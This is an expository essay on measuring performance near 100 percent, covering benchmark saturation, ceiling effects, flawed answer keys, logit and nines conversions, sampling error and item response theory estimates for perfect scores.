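# Capped Scores and Uncapped Ability: Measuring Performance Near 100 Percent

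## Scores with a maximum and the abilities behind them

A capped score is a measure of performance with a fixed maximum, such as the percentage of questions a student answers correctly or the percentage of games a player wins. A nine-year-old and a professional mathematician can both score 100 percent on a times-table test. Both scores are accurate, since both people know their tables, but the scores don't show how much more mathematics the mathematician can do.

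Teachers and psychologists have worked around this problem for decades. People who measure AI systems now face it constantly, because the leading systems score near the maximum on many of the tests designed for them. A line that flattens near 100 percent on a chart of AI progress can have several different causes.

### What goes into a score

Most measurement of AI systems relies on benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks, called items, with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so that different systems can take the same test. The answer key determines which answers count as correct. It may be a list of answers or, for programming tasks, a program that runs the submitted code and checks the result. Accuracy is the share of items on which the test-taker's answer agrees with the key, which can differ from the share answered correctly if the key contains errors.

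The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a researcher who tests whether a model can do math by writing 1,000 items, each asking for the product of two three-digit integers, and computing the model's accuracy. Concluding from that accuracy that the model can or can't do math requires a further inference, which may be wrong. The model may score well because it memorized the items during training, or score poorly despite having the ability because of something incidental, like the format of the question.

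Win rate, the equivalent for contests, is the share of games or head-to-head comparisons that a player wins. Like accuracy, it has a maximum of 100 percent, and it depends just as heavily on how strong the opponents are. A strong club player and a world champion can both win every game against a beginner.

A test is saturated when the leading systems score near the top and cannot be told apart statistically. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 widely used language-model benchmarks, using a formal index of how tightly the top five scores cluster. They found saturation in nearly half of the benchmarks, more often in the older ones. Human-level scores alone do not make a benchmark saturated under their definition, because systems that have all passed the human level may still differ measurably. Benchmarks also drop out of regular use quickly. Artificial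 Analysis, an independent testing company, now lists GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and MATH-500 (mathematics problems) as legacy evaluations on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

### Four limits behind a flat score

The plainest limit on a score is arithmetic, since nobody can answer 21 questions correctly out of 20. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on deliberately simple prompts, and the top five all reached 100 percent when one success in four tries was enough. A better model could only tie with them on that measure. The room for improvement also shrinks as scores approach the maximum, from 50 points for a system at 50 percent accuracy to two points for one at 98 percent.

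A test ceiling is the level of ability above which a test can no longer distinguish between test-takers. It comes from the items and the answer key, whereas the arithmetic cap comes from the use of percentages. The times-table test has a low ceiling because its items are easy. Adding some calculus would raise the ceiling without changing the arithmetic cap.

A faulty answer key can also cap scores, and the cap may be well below 100 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, the best score rose slowly from 74.9 to 80.9 percent over six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the dataset. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models did not solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4 percent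 of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole test. A system that did exactly what the problem descriptions asked would therefore probably level off in the mid-80s, however able it was.

The estimate is rough because a faulty answer key can also mark wrong answers as correct. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30 percent of the tasks in a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken, yet the best pass rate on it had reached 80.3 percent. Some of its tests are so lax that incomplete fixes pass.

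The task optimum is the best result that any player or solver could achieve on a task. In tic-tac-toe, two players who make no mistakes always draw, so a perfect player who meets only perfect opponents has a win rate of zero forever, and has nothing left to learn about the game. Somebody who guesses the tosses of a fair coin will be right about half the time in the long run, and no amount of extra skill will help. These are very low scores by the usual standards, and they are also complete. (Chess players count a draw as half a point, which would put the tic-tac-toe player at 50 percent. The optimum is the same either way.)

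Finally, the test-taker may have stopped improving. If a student scores 60 percent on a fair and difficult algebra exam at the end of three successive terms while some classmates score 85, she has reached her own limit, not the test's, because her classmates' results show that higher scores are possible. This is harder to establish for the best AI systems, which usually have no higher-scoring system to be compared with. Akhtar and colleagues use the word stagnation for a benchmark whose leaders are tied below its ceiling. They point out that such a benchmark may start to separate systems again once a new kind of model arrives. They also concede that stagnation and saturation are often hard to tell apart, since few benchmarks have a good estimate of where the ceiling lies.

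The score alone is rarely enough to tell whether the limit is in the measurement or in the ability. Suppose the fastest volunteers in a reaction-time experiment all have recorded times of 0.2 seconds. The clock may record only tenths of a second, or human nerves and muscles may be unable to go any faster. Timing the volunteers with a more precise clock might show which explanation is right.

A flat score can also have different causes, depending on which ability it is supposed to measure. For recalling the times tables correctly, 100 percent is the task optimum as well as the arithmetic cap, because no answer to seven times eight is better than 56, and both students have reached it. For mathematical ability in general, the same score is the ceiling of a very easy test. Akhtar and colleagues say in a footnote that if a benchmark was a valid measure of a task to begin with, its saturation means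 that the task can count as solved.

### The ceiling effect in statistics

A ceiling effect occurs when many of the people in a study score at or near the highest value an instrument can record. For example, a survey whose top income bracket is "$100,000 or more" gives a surgeon and a billionaire the same value. Health researchers routinely check for the effect but have no agreed threshold for it. *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure*, a study of older patients with spinal fractures in Japan, uses a threshold of more than 15 percent of patients at the top score, while *German validation of three ethics questionnaires* uses more than 10 percent of participants. These thresholds can identify clustering at the top score, but they cannot distinguish patients who have fully recovered from patients whose remaining difficulties the questionnaire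 doesn't cover.

Besides hiding a few top performers, ceiling effects distort a group's summary statistics. A simulation in *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* replaced every value above 33 with 33 and compared summary statistics before and after. The cap made the mean too low and affected the median less. It distorted the measured spread most, because it pulls in the high values and also shifts the mean from which the spread is calculated. So a group near a ceiling looks more uniform than it is. A ceiling can also hide the effect of a treatment. A year of excellent tutoring would not change either student's score on the times-table test, and a careless evaluator might conclude that tutoring does nothing.

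A ceiling can even reverse a ranking based on the sum of capped scores. Suppose an exam has an arithmetic part and a vocabulary part, each worth up to 20 points. Ana scores 20 in arithmetic and 12 in vocabulary, and Ben scores 17 in each, so Ben ranks higher by 34 to 32. But Ana reached the maximum in arithmetic, so her score there may understate her ability. If the arithmetic part had 15 more, harder questions, Ana might score 30 on it while Ben stayed at 17, which would put her ahead by 42 to 34.

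The standard remedy in education is a harder test. Educators call a test meant for older students an above-level test. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) drew on the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971 and has followed more than 6,000 people. The study found most of them in seventh and eighth grade through standardized tests their schools already gave, and invited those in the top few percentage points to talent searches for further testing. The differences that above-level tests reveal appear to be real. Even within the top 1 percent of students, according to the Jack Kent Cooke Foundation's *Above-Level Testing is an Important Tool for Assessing the Educational Needs* (2018), higher scores go with greater accomplishments in adulthood. This is a correlation reported in a leaflet that promotes above-level testing, but it is hard to reconcile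 with the idea that students near the top of an ordinary school test are all about equally able.

### Order, steps and ratios

Even if a harder test or a mathematical conversion separates the people at the top, we still need to know whether a gap of ten points represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) introduced the classic vocabulary for this question. It sorts scales by which changes to the numbers still let them represent what they are meant to represent.

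An ordinal scale shows only the order of the things measured. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. Squaring all the hardness numbers, or changing them in any other way that keeps their order, loses no information. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the thing measured. The only changes that lose no information are multiplying every value by the same positive number and adding a constant, x′ = ax + b. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful, and only the multiplication is still allowed.

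Temperature shows the difference between the last two. The step from 10°C to 20°C is the same size as the step from 20°C to 30°C, and the two steps are also equal in Fahrenheit, at 18 degrees each. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. On the Kelvin scale, which supports ratios because it starts at absolute zero, they are about 293 and 283, so the warmer one is about 3.5 percent higher.

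Accuracy is a ratio scale for the number of correct answers, since 20 correct answers are twice as many as 10. It is a much weaker scale for the ability behind those answers. Somebody who gets six out of ten on a math test is probably better at math than somebody who gets four, but Lewis (2026) observes in *General capability* that it would be absurd to call the first person 50 percent better. Stevens took a similar view of test results, listing raw scores among the ordinal scales in a 1959 table that *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces.

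The difference between a capped score and the ability behind it matters a great deal for claims about progress. For example, a system's accuracy on a test might rise from 60 to 95 percent over four years.

| Year | Accuracy | Questions per mistake | Halvings of the error rate since year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 80% | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 90% | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 95% | 20 | 3 |

Progress slows when measured by accuracy, with yearly gains of 20, 10 and then 5 points, but speeds up when measured by questions per mistake, with gains of 2.5, 5 and then 10. The number of times the error rate has halved rises by exactly one each year. All three columns describe the same answers to the same questions, and all three show that the system improved every year.

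Each column is an increasing function of the others, so the columns agree on order, because x > y implies f(x) > f(y) for any increasing function f. But an increasing function can stretch one part of the scale and compress another, so it can change which of two gains is larger. Comparisons between gains are safe in general only if f has the form ax + b. The same limit applies to claims about acceleration or slowdown, because speed is the size of a gain divided by the time it took. The essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* therefore advises checking the units before using benchmark scores to measure AI progress.

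Even the ranking of abilities is reliable only below the test's maximum score. At the maximum, many levels of ability produce the same score, and converting the scores to another scale cannot distinguish them.

Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993), object to using Stevens's scheme to guide the design of statistical software, and complain that people who rely on it ignore both the early criticisms and several decades of work in data analysis. The table above needs only arithmetic, so it does not depend on who is right. Whether any scale of AI ability has equal steps is a separate dispute, and Lewis thinks that no current scale does.

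A score near 100 percent may show that an ability is complete, or only that the test cannot measure further improvement. Evidence for distinguishing the two cases comes from mathematical theory, comparisons with proven optima, audits of answer keys, repeated trials, studies of systems that tie at the top, and trends on scales that combine many tests.

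## Converting a percentage into odds, logits and nines

The simplest way to remove the maximum from a score is to divide successes by failures instead of by the total. If p is the share of questions a system answers correctly, its odds of success are p/(1−p). A system that gets 90 percent right has nine successes for every failure, so its odds are 9. Odds have no upper limit, but they are lopsided, because scores below 50 percent give odds between 0 and 1 while scores above 50 percent give odds anywhere above 1. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds removes this imbalance and gives the logit, ln(p/(1−p)), which is 0 at 50 percent, −2.20 at 10 percent and +2.20 at 90 percent.

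The probit is a similar conversion based on the bell curve. About 97.7 percent of a bell curve lies below the point two standard deviations above its average, so a score of 97.7 percent has a probit of about 2. Reliability engineers often prefer to count nines, calculated as −log₁₀(1−p). An error rate of one in a hundred is two nines, and one in a thousand is three.

| Score | Odds | Logit | Probit | Nines |
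|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 | 2.33 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 6.91 | 3.09 | 3 |

Each of the last two rows has a tenth of the errors of the row above it. The count of nines rises by exactly one each time, by definition. The logit rises by a nearly constant amount, 2.40 and then 2.31. Cutting the errors to a tenth divides the denominator of the odds, p/(1−p), by ten and barely changes the numerator, which goes from 0.9 to 0.99 and then to 0.999. The odds therefore grow by a factor of 11, then 10.1, and eventually almost exactly 10, so the rise in the logit approaches the natural logarithm of 10, which is 2.30.

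The probit behaves differently, with steps of 1.04 and 0.76, because the tails of a bell curve thin out very fast. The logit and probit curves almost coincide between 30 and 70 percent after suitable rescaling. Cramer (2003), in *The origins and development of the logit model*, attributes this to "sheer algebraic coincidence". The curves separate near 100 percent, where people most want a conversion.

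### The same progress, faster or slower

Suppose a system scores 50, 80 and 95 percent on the same test in three successive years.

| Scale | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 30 | 15 |
| Probits | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Logits | 1.39 | 1.56 |
| Nines | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Odds | 3 | 15 |

Depending on the row, progress halved, held roughly steady, picked up a little or grew fivefold. As in the earlier example of error rates, the test results fit every row equally well, because anyone with the logits can recover the percentages exactly using p = 1/(1+e^(−logit)).

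Steady growth in logits always looks like a slowdown in points once the score is past 50 percent, because the curve relating the two flattens. According to *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026), a small change in the logit changes the score by p(1−p) times as much, where p is the score as a fraction. That is 25 points per logit at 50 percent and about one point per logit at 99 percent.

More data can show which kind of curve best predicts future scores. *Long-Horizon Scaling* fitted two kinds to early results and used them to predict 90 later averages. The S-shaped logistic curve had a root-mean-square error, which weights large misses more heavily, of 2.50 points, against 2.83 for a curve that is straight in the logarithm of time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted two S-shaped curves and a straight line to the record scores on several AI benchmarks, using a criterion that penalizes extra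 parameters. The straight line did best on two mathematics benchmarks, narrowly on GSM8K (43.5 against 44.3 for the logistic curve, where lower is better) and more clearly on MATH. But there were only 9 or 10 record scores for each, and a straight line that keeps rising must eventually pass 100 percent.

Results like these help forecasters, but they don't show that one logit stands for a fixed amount of ability. A curve that predicts percentages well makes the same predictions when converted to any other scale.

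Fitting an S-curve is especially risky when the ceiling is unknown. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst invented the logistic function to describe population growth. According to Cramer, Verhulst fitted it to Belgium's population in 1815, 1830 and 1845 and obtained an upper limit of 6.6 million. Belgium's population was 10.2 million when Cramer wrote.

### Sampling error near the top

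A score on a finite test is only an estimate of how often the system would succeed on similar questions. If the items are a random sample from a large pool and the answers are independent, the standard error of the percentage is √(p(1−p)/n), where n is the number of items. Dividing by the exchange rate p(1−p) gives the standard error of the logit, about 1/√(np(1−p)). The two move in opposite directions as the score rises. For a test of 1,000 items:

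| Score | Standard error in points | Standard error in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| 99% | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 99.9% | 0.10 | 1.0 |

For scores near 100 percent, the standard error in logits is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of mistakes. A system that scores 99.9 percent on this test has made one mistake, so its standard error is about one logit. The range within two standard errors of its score runs from about one mistake in 140 questions to one in 7,400.

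The same arithmetic weakens the apparent acceleration in the three-year example. If each score came from its own sample of 1,000 questions, the second gain would exceed the first by 0.17 logits, with a standard error of 0.22, which is too small a difference to distinguish from steady progress. In percentage points, the gain fell from 30 to 15, a drop of about five times its standard error.

These formulas are unreliable near 0 and 100 percent. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) examines the textbook 95 percent confidence interval for a percentage. When the true rate is 0.5 percent, the interval contains it 94.5 percent of the time with 591 trials, but only 79.2 percent of the time with 592. By symmetry, the same is true for a system whose true accuracy is 99.5 percent. The interval based on the logit performs well away from 0 and 100 percent, but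 Brown and colleagues found it needlessly wide. For small samples they recommend two other methods, one of which also helps with perfect scores.

### Perfect scores

A system that answers all 20 questions correctly has odds of 20 to 0 and an infinite logit. The formula is working as intended, because 100 percent is the success rate that makes 20 out of 20 most likely, and its logit is infinity. But nobody should take the estimate literally. The statistics blog Publishable Stuff (2013) gives the example of a person who owns one computer, a Mac. One out of one is 100 percent, but it would be rash to conclude that the person will certainly buy another Mac.

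The usual way to keep the logit finite at 0 or 100 percent is to add half a success and half a failure to the counts before taking the logarithm, which gives ln((x+½)/(n−x+½)) for x correct answers out of n. A score of 20 out of 20 then has a logit of ln 41, or 3.71. The correction also reduces the estimate's average error in large samples. *On iterative adjustment of responses for the reduction of bias* (Kosmidis, 2009) traces it to papers by Haldane and Anscombe in the 1950s.

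The corrected logit for a perfect score depends only on the length of the test. It is 3.71 for 20 questions, 5.30 for 100 and 7.60 for 1,000. A chart of corrected logits could therefore show a large jump when testers added questions, even if the system stayed the same. Kosmidis points out that fixed corrections also give different results when the same data are grouped differently. Splitting the 1,000 questions into ten subject sections and adding the half-counts to each section lowers the combined logit from 7.60 to 5.30. He also reports that no single constant is best in every setting.

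In a Bayesian analysis, the same kind of assumption is explicit. The analyst starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each success rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. One standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, works as if the system had already produced half a success and half a failure. After 20 successes in 20 trials, the average estimate is 20.5/21, or 97.6 percent. This corresponds to odds of 41, the same as with the half-count correction. The table of intervals in Brown and colleagues implies a 95 percent range from 88.3 to 100 percent.

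The estimate depends on the prior. A prior that treats all percentages as equally plausible adds a whole success and a whole failure, which lowers the logit from 3.71 to 3.04. After a perfect score, the data limit only how low the logit could plausibly be, so any upper limit has to come from the prior. A prior that treats all logits as equally plausible sets no upper limit and therefore gives no usable estimate.

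The half-count correction can therefore mislead when comparing two systems. Agresti (1999), in *On Logit Confidence Intervals for the Odds Ratio with Small Samples*, tested confidence intervals for the ratio of two groups' odds, using 10,000 random pairs of success rates and ten trials per group. Intervals based on half-counts performed well until the true ratio passed about 11 and deteriorated seriously above about 55. For large enough ratios, they never contained the true value. Agresti recommends extending the interval to infinity on the appropriate side when one of the counts is zero, which gives a perfect scorer a lower bound but no upper bound.

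### Guessing floors

Some tests also have a floor above zero. A system that guesses at random on four-option questions will get about 25 percent right (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*). The standard correction assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly. If p is the raw score and c is the chance level, the share of answers known is (p−c)/(1−c), so a raw score of 62.5 percent on a four-option test corresponds to knowing half the answers.

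Correcting for chance allows comparison between formats with different numbers of options. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), which examines whether language models can identify the numerical precision they run at, uses a chance level of one third for some question formats and one half for another. A raw score of 60 percent becomes 40 percent when chance is one third and 20 percent when chance is one half.

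The same assumption changes the odds. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a logistic curve that starts at the guessing floor c instead of at zero, and solving that curve for ability gives adjusted odds of (p−c)/(1−p). On a four-option test, a score of 30 percent has an ordinary logit of −0.85 and an adjusted logit of −2.64. At 99 percent, the ordinary logit is 4.60 and the adjusted one is 4.30. Near 100 percent, the adjustment lowers every logit by about 0.29, so it barely changes the size of gains there.

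Correcting for guessing can still reverse a conclusion about a trend that starts at lower scores. If the scores of 50, 80 and 95 percent came from a four-option test, the adjusted logits would be −0.69, 1.01 and 2.64. The gains would be 1.70 and then 1.63, so the small acceleration would become a small slowdown. A system that scores below 25 percent through bad luck has no valid adjusted odds, because the formula gives a negative number.

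Assuming that test-takers guess blindly is also a simplification. Those who can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time, and the correction will count some of those lucky guesses as knowledge.

### What the conversion leaves out

The logit scale is infinite, but a test of 1,000 questions has only 1,001 possible scores. Its highest finite logit is 6.91, for 999 correct answers. Adding half a count to both the right and wrong totals gives a perfect score a finite logit of 7.60. The conversion adds no information, so tied systems stay tied. If the answer key is wrong on 1 percent of the items, a system that answers everything correctly will score 99 percent, or 4.60 logits.

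A model's logit also depends on the mix of items it is tested on. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models go beyond what a user asked for, divides its tasks into three stages and computes smoothed logits for 16 models. The average logit across models is +0.13 on one stage and −2.22 on another, which correspond to pass rates of roughly 53 and 10 percent. The models are the same in both stages, so the difference comes from the tasks. The hardest stage was also harder for some models than for others, so changing the mix of tasks could change the gaps between models as well as their average logit.

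When a test mixes easy and hard items, raising a system's logit by the same amount on every item raises the logit of its overall score by less. Suppose a system has a 99 percent chance of success on half of the items and a 50 percent chance on the other half, for an overall score of 74.5 percent. If its logit rises by 1 on every item, its chances become 99.6 and 73.1 percent, and its overall score becomes 86.4 percent. The logit of the overall score rises by only 0.77, because taking the logit of an average percentage gives a different result from averaging the logits of the items.

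### Where the logit has a justification

The logit is the natural scale when a change multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the starting success rate. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), for instance, models the chance that a language model makes a correct replacement as the load on it increases. Each part of the load contributes a certain number of logits, and a change of d logits multiplies the odds by e^d. This can be checked against data. If a longer prompt halves the odds, it should lower a success rate of 80 percent to 67 percent, and one of 95 percent to 90.5 percent. If the odds halve across the whole range, the prompt's effect is constant on the logit scale.

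Epidemiologists have a separate reason to use odds. In a case-control study, researchers choose how many sick and how many healthy people to recruit, so the percentage of participants who are sick doesn't show how common the disease is outside the study. Doubling the number of healthy participants roughly halves the odds of sickness among both smokers and nonsmokers, so the ratio between the two odds stays about the same. Cramer says the logit arises naturally in such work.

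Logits are also used to weigh evidence. In Bayesian reasoning, each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds that a claim is true, so its effect on the logit is additive. An appendix to *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of how the language model Llama-2 handles competing objectives, explains why ordinary probabilities are too insensitive for this purpose near 0 and 1. Going from 99 to 99.9999 percent confidence adds less than one percentage point, but it takes evidence that is about 10,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This justifies using logits for degrees of belief, but a test score is a frequency of correct answers, and it can rise from 99 to 99.9 percent without any accumulation of evidence.

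Using the logit to measure the ability behind a test score is mostly a convention. Toxicologists in the 1930s used the probit because they assumed that insects' tolerance for poison followed a bell curve. When the statistician Joseph Berkson proposed the logit in 1944, critics objected that it had no comparable justification. According to Cramer, it spread anyway, partly because it was easier to calculate by hand. The economist Daniel McFadden later justified it with a theory of how people choose between options, but getting a question right is not obviously a choice of that kind. Models that estimate ability and difficulty together still have to assume a curve like the logit or probit.

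There is a more specific argument for using nines, at least for language models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a model's prediction error on each token (a word or piece of a word) falls as a power law in training compute. If an answer requires many tokens, each with a small and independent chance of error, the error rate for whole answers is approximately the sum of those chances. It therefore falls with the same exponent, and the number of nines rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. At a commonly used estimate of the exponent, halving the errors takes about 90 times as much training compute. Adding a nine would take roughly three million times as much, if nothing else about the training improved.

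The argument depends on the independence assumption and on a test where error can keep falling toward zero. Even when both conditions are met, Fogelson and colleagues say that the right scale depends on what people value. Somebody who asks a model ten questions a week will hardly notice a rise from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, but a company that handles a million requests a day will have 900 fewer daily mistakes.

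## Why an easy test says little about a strong test-taker

The logit of a score depends on how hard the test was, so logits from different tests are not comparable. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' abilities and items' difficulties together, on one scale. Psychologists developed it for school and intelligence tests, and researchers now apply it to AI systems. It also includes a formula for how precisely a test measures ability at each level. Precision is very low for test-takers whose ability is far above the difficulty of the items.

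The psychometrician Frederic Lord wanted a measure of ability that would stay the same when the test items changed. His *A Theory of Test Scores* (1952) describes one group taking two tests of the same ability. If most scores are near the bottom on one test and near the top on the other, an observer might conclude from the first that most of the group is incompetent and from the second that most of the group is very able.

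### One curve for ability and difficulty

The simplest item response model comes from the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. In *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology* (1961), he took the odds of a correct answer to be the person's ability multiplied by the item's easiness. A person with an ability of 6 facing an item with an easiness of one half has odds of 3 to 1, or a 75 percent chance of success.

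Taking logarithms turns the product into a difference. If θ is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both in logits, the chance of success is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ−b))).

A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. An advantage of 1 logit raises the chance to 73 percent, 3 logits to 95.3 percent and 6 logits to 99.75 percent. (Elo ratings use the same curve, with an opponent in place of the item.) The zero point is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every ability and difficulty does not change the predictions.

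The link function is the assumed curve that connects θ−b to the chance of success. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, points out that the choice of curve is partly a convention. Any rising curve will do for a single item, because choosing one defines the ability scale. Once that curve is fixed, data can support or refute the curves assumed for all the other items.

Lord used the bell curve behind the probit, and Birnbaum used the logistic curve above. After rescaling, the success rates on the two curves never differ by more than one percentage point, but a success rate of 99.75 percent means an ability of 6.0 on the logistic curve and only about 4.8 on the bell curve. An ability of 6 means one mistake in about 400 items on the logistic curve and one in about 4,800 on the bell curve.

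### Discrimination, guessing and slips

In the Rasch model, all items are equally good at separating strong test-takers from weak ones. The two-parameter model lets items differ by giving each one a discrimination, a, which multiplies θ−b in the formula. When θ−b is 1 logit, a person has an 88 percent chance of success on an item with a discrimination of 2, but a 62 percent chance if the discrimination is 0.5.

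Birnbaum had evidence that real items differ in this way. In five English-language tests taken by 3,805 people, the correlation between success on an item and the total score ranged from about 0.31 to 0.67, even after excluding the top and bottom 5 percent of items. Chance variation in a sample of that size would be only about 0.02.

Discrimination also affects how much each correct answer counts. In the Rasch model, the number of correct answers carries all the test's information about ability, so it makes no difference which items a person got right. In the two-parameter model, the equivalent total is the sum of the discriminations of the items answered correctly. Birnbaum gives an extreme example of four items with discriminations of 100, 100, 1 and 1. Two people who each get two items right could have totals of 200 and 2.

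A third parameter, c, is the guessing floor. The American psychometrician Benjamin Wright, a follower of Rasch, objected to it in *A Critique of 3-PL IRT Estimation* (1995). He argued that it attaches guessing to the items and so penalizes everyone who takes them, although only a few people benefit from lucky guesses.

A fourth parameter, d, sets an upper limit below 1 for test-takers who know the answer but slip. The formula is then

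P = c + (d−c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ−b))).

*Item Discrimination, Guessing and Carelessness Asymptotes* calls the upper limit in this formula a "carelessness" parameter. Barton and Lord tested it on four sets of student results in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model* (1981). It improved the fit in only two of them, and the students' estimated abilities hardly changed. The upper limit can matter much more for test-takers near the ceiling. On 100 equally difficult items, 99 correct answers give an estimated ability 4.6 logits above the difficulty and 98 give 3.9, so one careless mistake lowers the estimate by 0.7.

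### How precisely a test measures

Two quantities determine how much a single answer reveals about ability. One is how fast the chance of success changes as ability changes. In the two-parameter model, a small increase in ability raises P by aP(1−P) times as much. The other is the random variation in the answer, which has a variance of P(1−P). Statisticians define the information from an item as the square of the first quantity divided by the second, which comes to a²P(1−P). If the answers are independent, the information from different items adds up:

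I(θ) = Σ a²P(1−P).

The standard error of the ability estimate is approximately 1/√I(θ). One example is a test of 100 items, all with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.

| Ability | Chance of success per item | Expected mistakes | Test information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 25 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 4.7 | 4.5 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.0 |

The error is ten times as large at an ability of 6 as at an ability of 0. In the bottom row, the information almost equals the expected number of mistakes, because P is so close to 1 that P(1−P) is nearly 1−P. Strong test-takers make hardly any mistakes on an easy test, so it gives little information about their ability.

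Even the figure of 2.0 is too optimistic, because the formula is valid only if estimates scatter around the true ability in a bell curve, which requires a reasonable number of both right and wrong answers. A person with an ability of 6 has a 78 percent chance of getting all 100 items right, and a person with an ability of 8 has a 97 percent chance, so the two will usually get the same score.

Using more discriminating items of the same difficulty can make the estimate of a strong test-taker's ability less precise. Doubling the discrimination of all 100 items halves the error at an ability of 0, from 0.20 to 0.10, but raises it from 2.0 to about 20 at an ability of 6. The new items better distinguish people whose ability is close to the items' difficulty, but almost everyone well above that level gets them right.

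Slips also make estimates of high ability less precise. If strong test-takers fail 2 percent of items for reasons unrelated to ability (d = 0.98), the standard error at an ability of 6 rises from 2.0 to 6.1. Test-takers at that level make about ten times as many mistakes as they would without slips, but nearly all of those mistakes are slips, which provide almost no information about ability.

### More items or harder ones

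Lengthening an easy test reduces the standard error slowly, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items. Going from 100 items to 400 halves the error at an ability of 6, from 2.0 to 1.0. Reducing it to 0.20, the original test's standard error for average test-takers, would take about 10,100 items.

A hundred items with a difficulty of 6 would give the same precision. A single item of that difficulty provides 0.25 units of information, slightly more than all 100 easy items together. Adding ten such items to the original test would cut the error from 2.0 to 0.6. This is also why gifted children take tests meant for older students.

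Rasch (1964), in *Objective Comparisons*, describes an intelligence test for recruits to the Danish army. A month before the test was due to be used, two of its four parts, on verbal analogies and figure combinations, proved "far too easy" for people with unlimited time. Rasch had no time to write harder items, so he imposed stricter time limits, and the scores spread out satisfactorily. But this spoiled the two parts as tests of capacity, because the scores now also depended on how fast people worked. The model fitted again only after he grouped people by the number of items they had completed and analyzed each group separately. Time pressure can therefore separate the top scorers on an easy test by speed rather than by the ability the test was meant to measure.

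Adaptive testing gives harder items to stronger test-takers. After each answer, the testing program updates its estimate of the test-taker's ability and picks the most informative item at that level. In the Rasch model, this is the item whose difficulty is closest to the estimate. The test-taker has about an even chance of getting it right. Fifty perfectly matched items give a standard error of 0.28 at any level of ability.

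The method still needs items that are hard enough. If the hardest items in the pool have a difficulty of 2, a test-taker with an ability of 6 will soon be answering only those, with a 98 percent chance of success on each. After fifty of them, the standard error of the ability estimate is 1.06.

### What ability to assign to a perfect score

A perfect score has an infinite logit, and item response models have the same problem. The usual way to estimate ability is maximum likelihood, which picks the ability that makes the observed answers most probable. In the models without slips or with a fixed slip rate, the chance of success on every item rises with ability. The chance of a perfect score therefore rises too, whatever the mix of item difficulties, so no finite ability maximizes it.

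Here too, a perfect score gives only a lower limit on ability. On the 100-item test above, a person with an ability of 3.5 would get a perfect score only about 5 percent of the time, so an ability much lower than that is implausible.

Analysts who need a finite estimate have to add something to the likelihood. One option is a prior, often a bell curve describing how abilities are distributed among test-takers. Another is to multiply the likelihood by a weight before maximizing it, which Thomas Warm (1985) proposed in his thesis, *Weighted Likelihood Estimation of ability in item response theory*, to reduce the bias of maximum likelihood on short tests. Bechger and Partchev (2020) explain in *Hot on the Trail of Warm* that this weight is the square root of the test information. It shrinks toward zero at abilities where the test measures poorly, which pulls extreme estimates back toward the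 difficulty of the items. Magis and Verhelst (2016) proved in *On the Finiteness of the Weighted Likelihood Estimator of Ability* that the weighted estimate is always finite in models with one to four parameters, whatever the items and the answers.

The methods give similar estimates for an ordinary score but very different ones for a perfect score. The table shows their estimates for the 100-item test, with priors centered on 0.

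| Method | Ability for 80 correct | Ability for 100 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1.39 | infinite |
| Warm's weighting | 1.37 | 5.30 |
| Prior with a standard deviation of 1 | 1.31 | 3.36 |
| Prior with a standard deviation of 2 | 1.37 | 4.48 |
| Prior with a standard deviation of 10 | 1.39 | 7.23 |

Widening the prior from 1 to 10 changes the estimated ability by 0.08 logits for 80 correct answers, but by 3.87 logits for a perfect score. With the narrowest prior, the estimate for a perfect score is below 3.5, the ability at which a test-taker would get a perfect score one time in 20. So if a system made no mistakes, a published ability of, say, 4.5 mainly reflects the analyst's assumptions.

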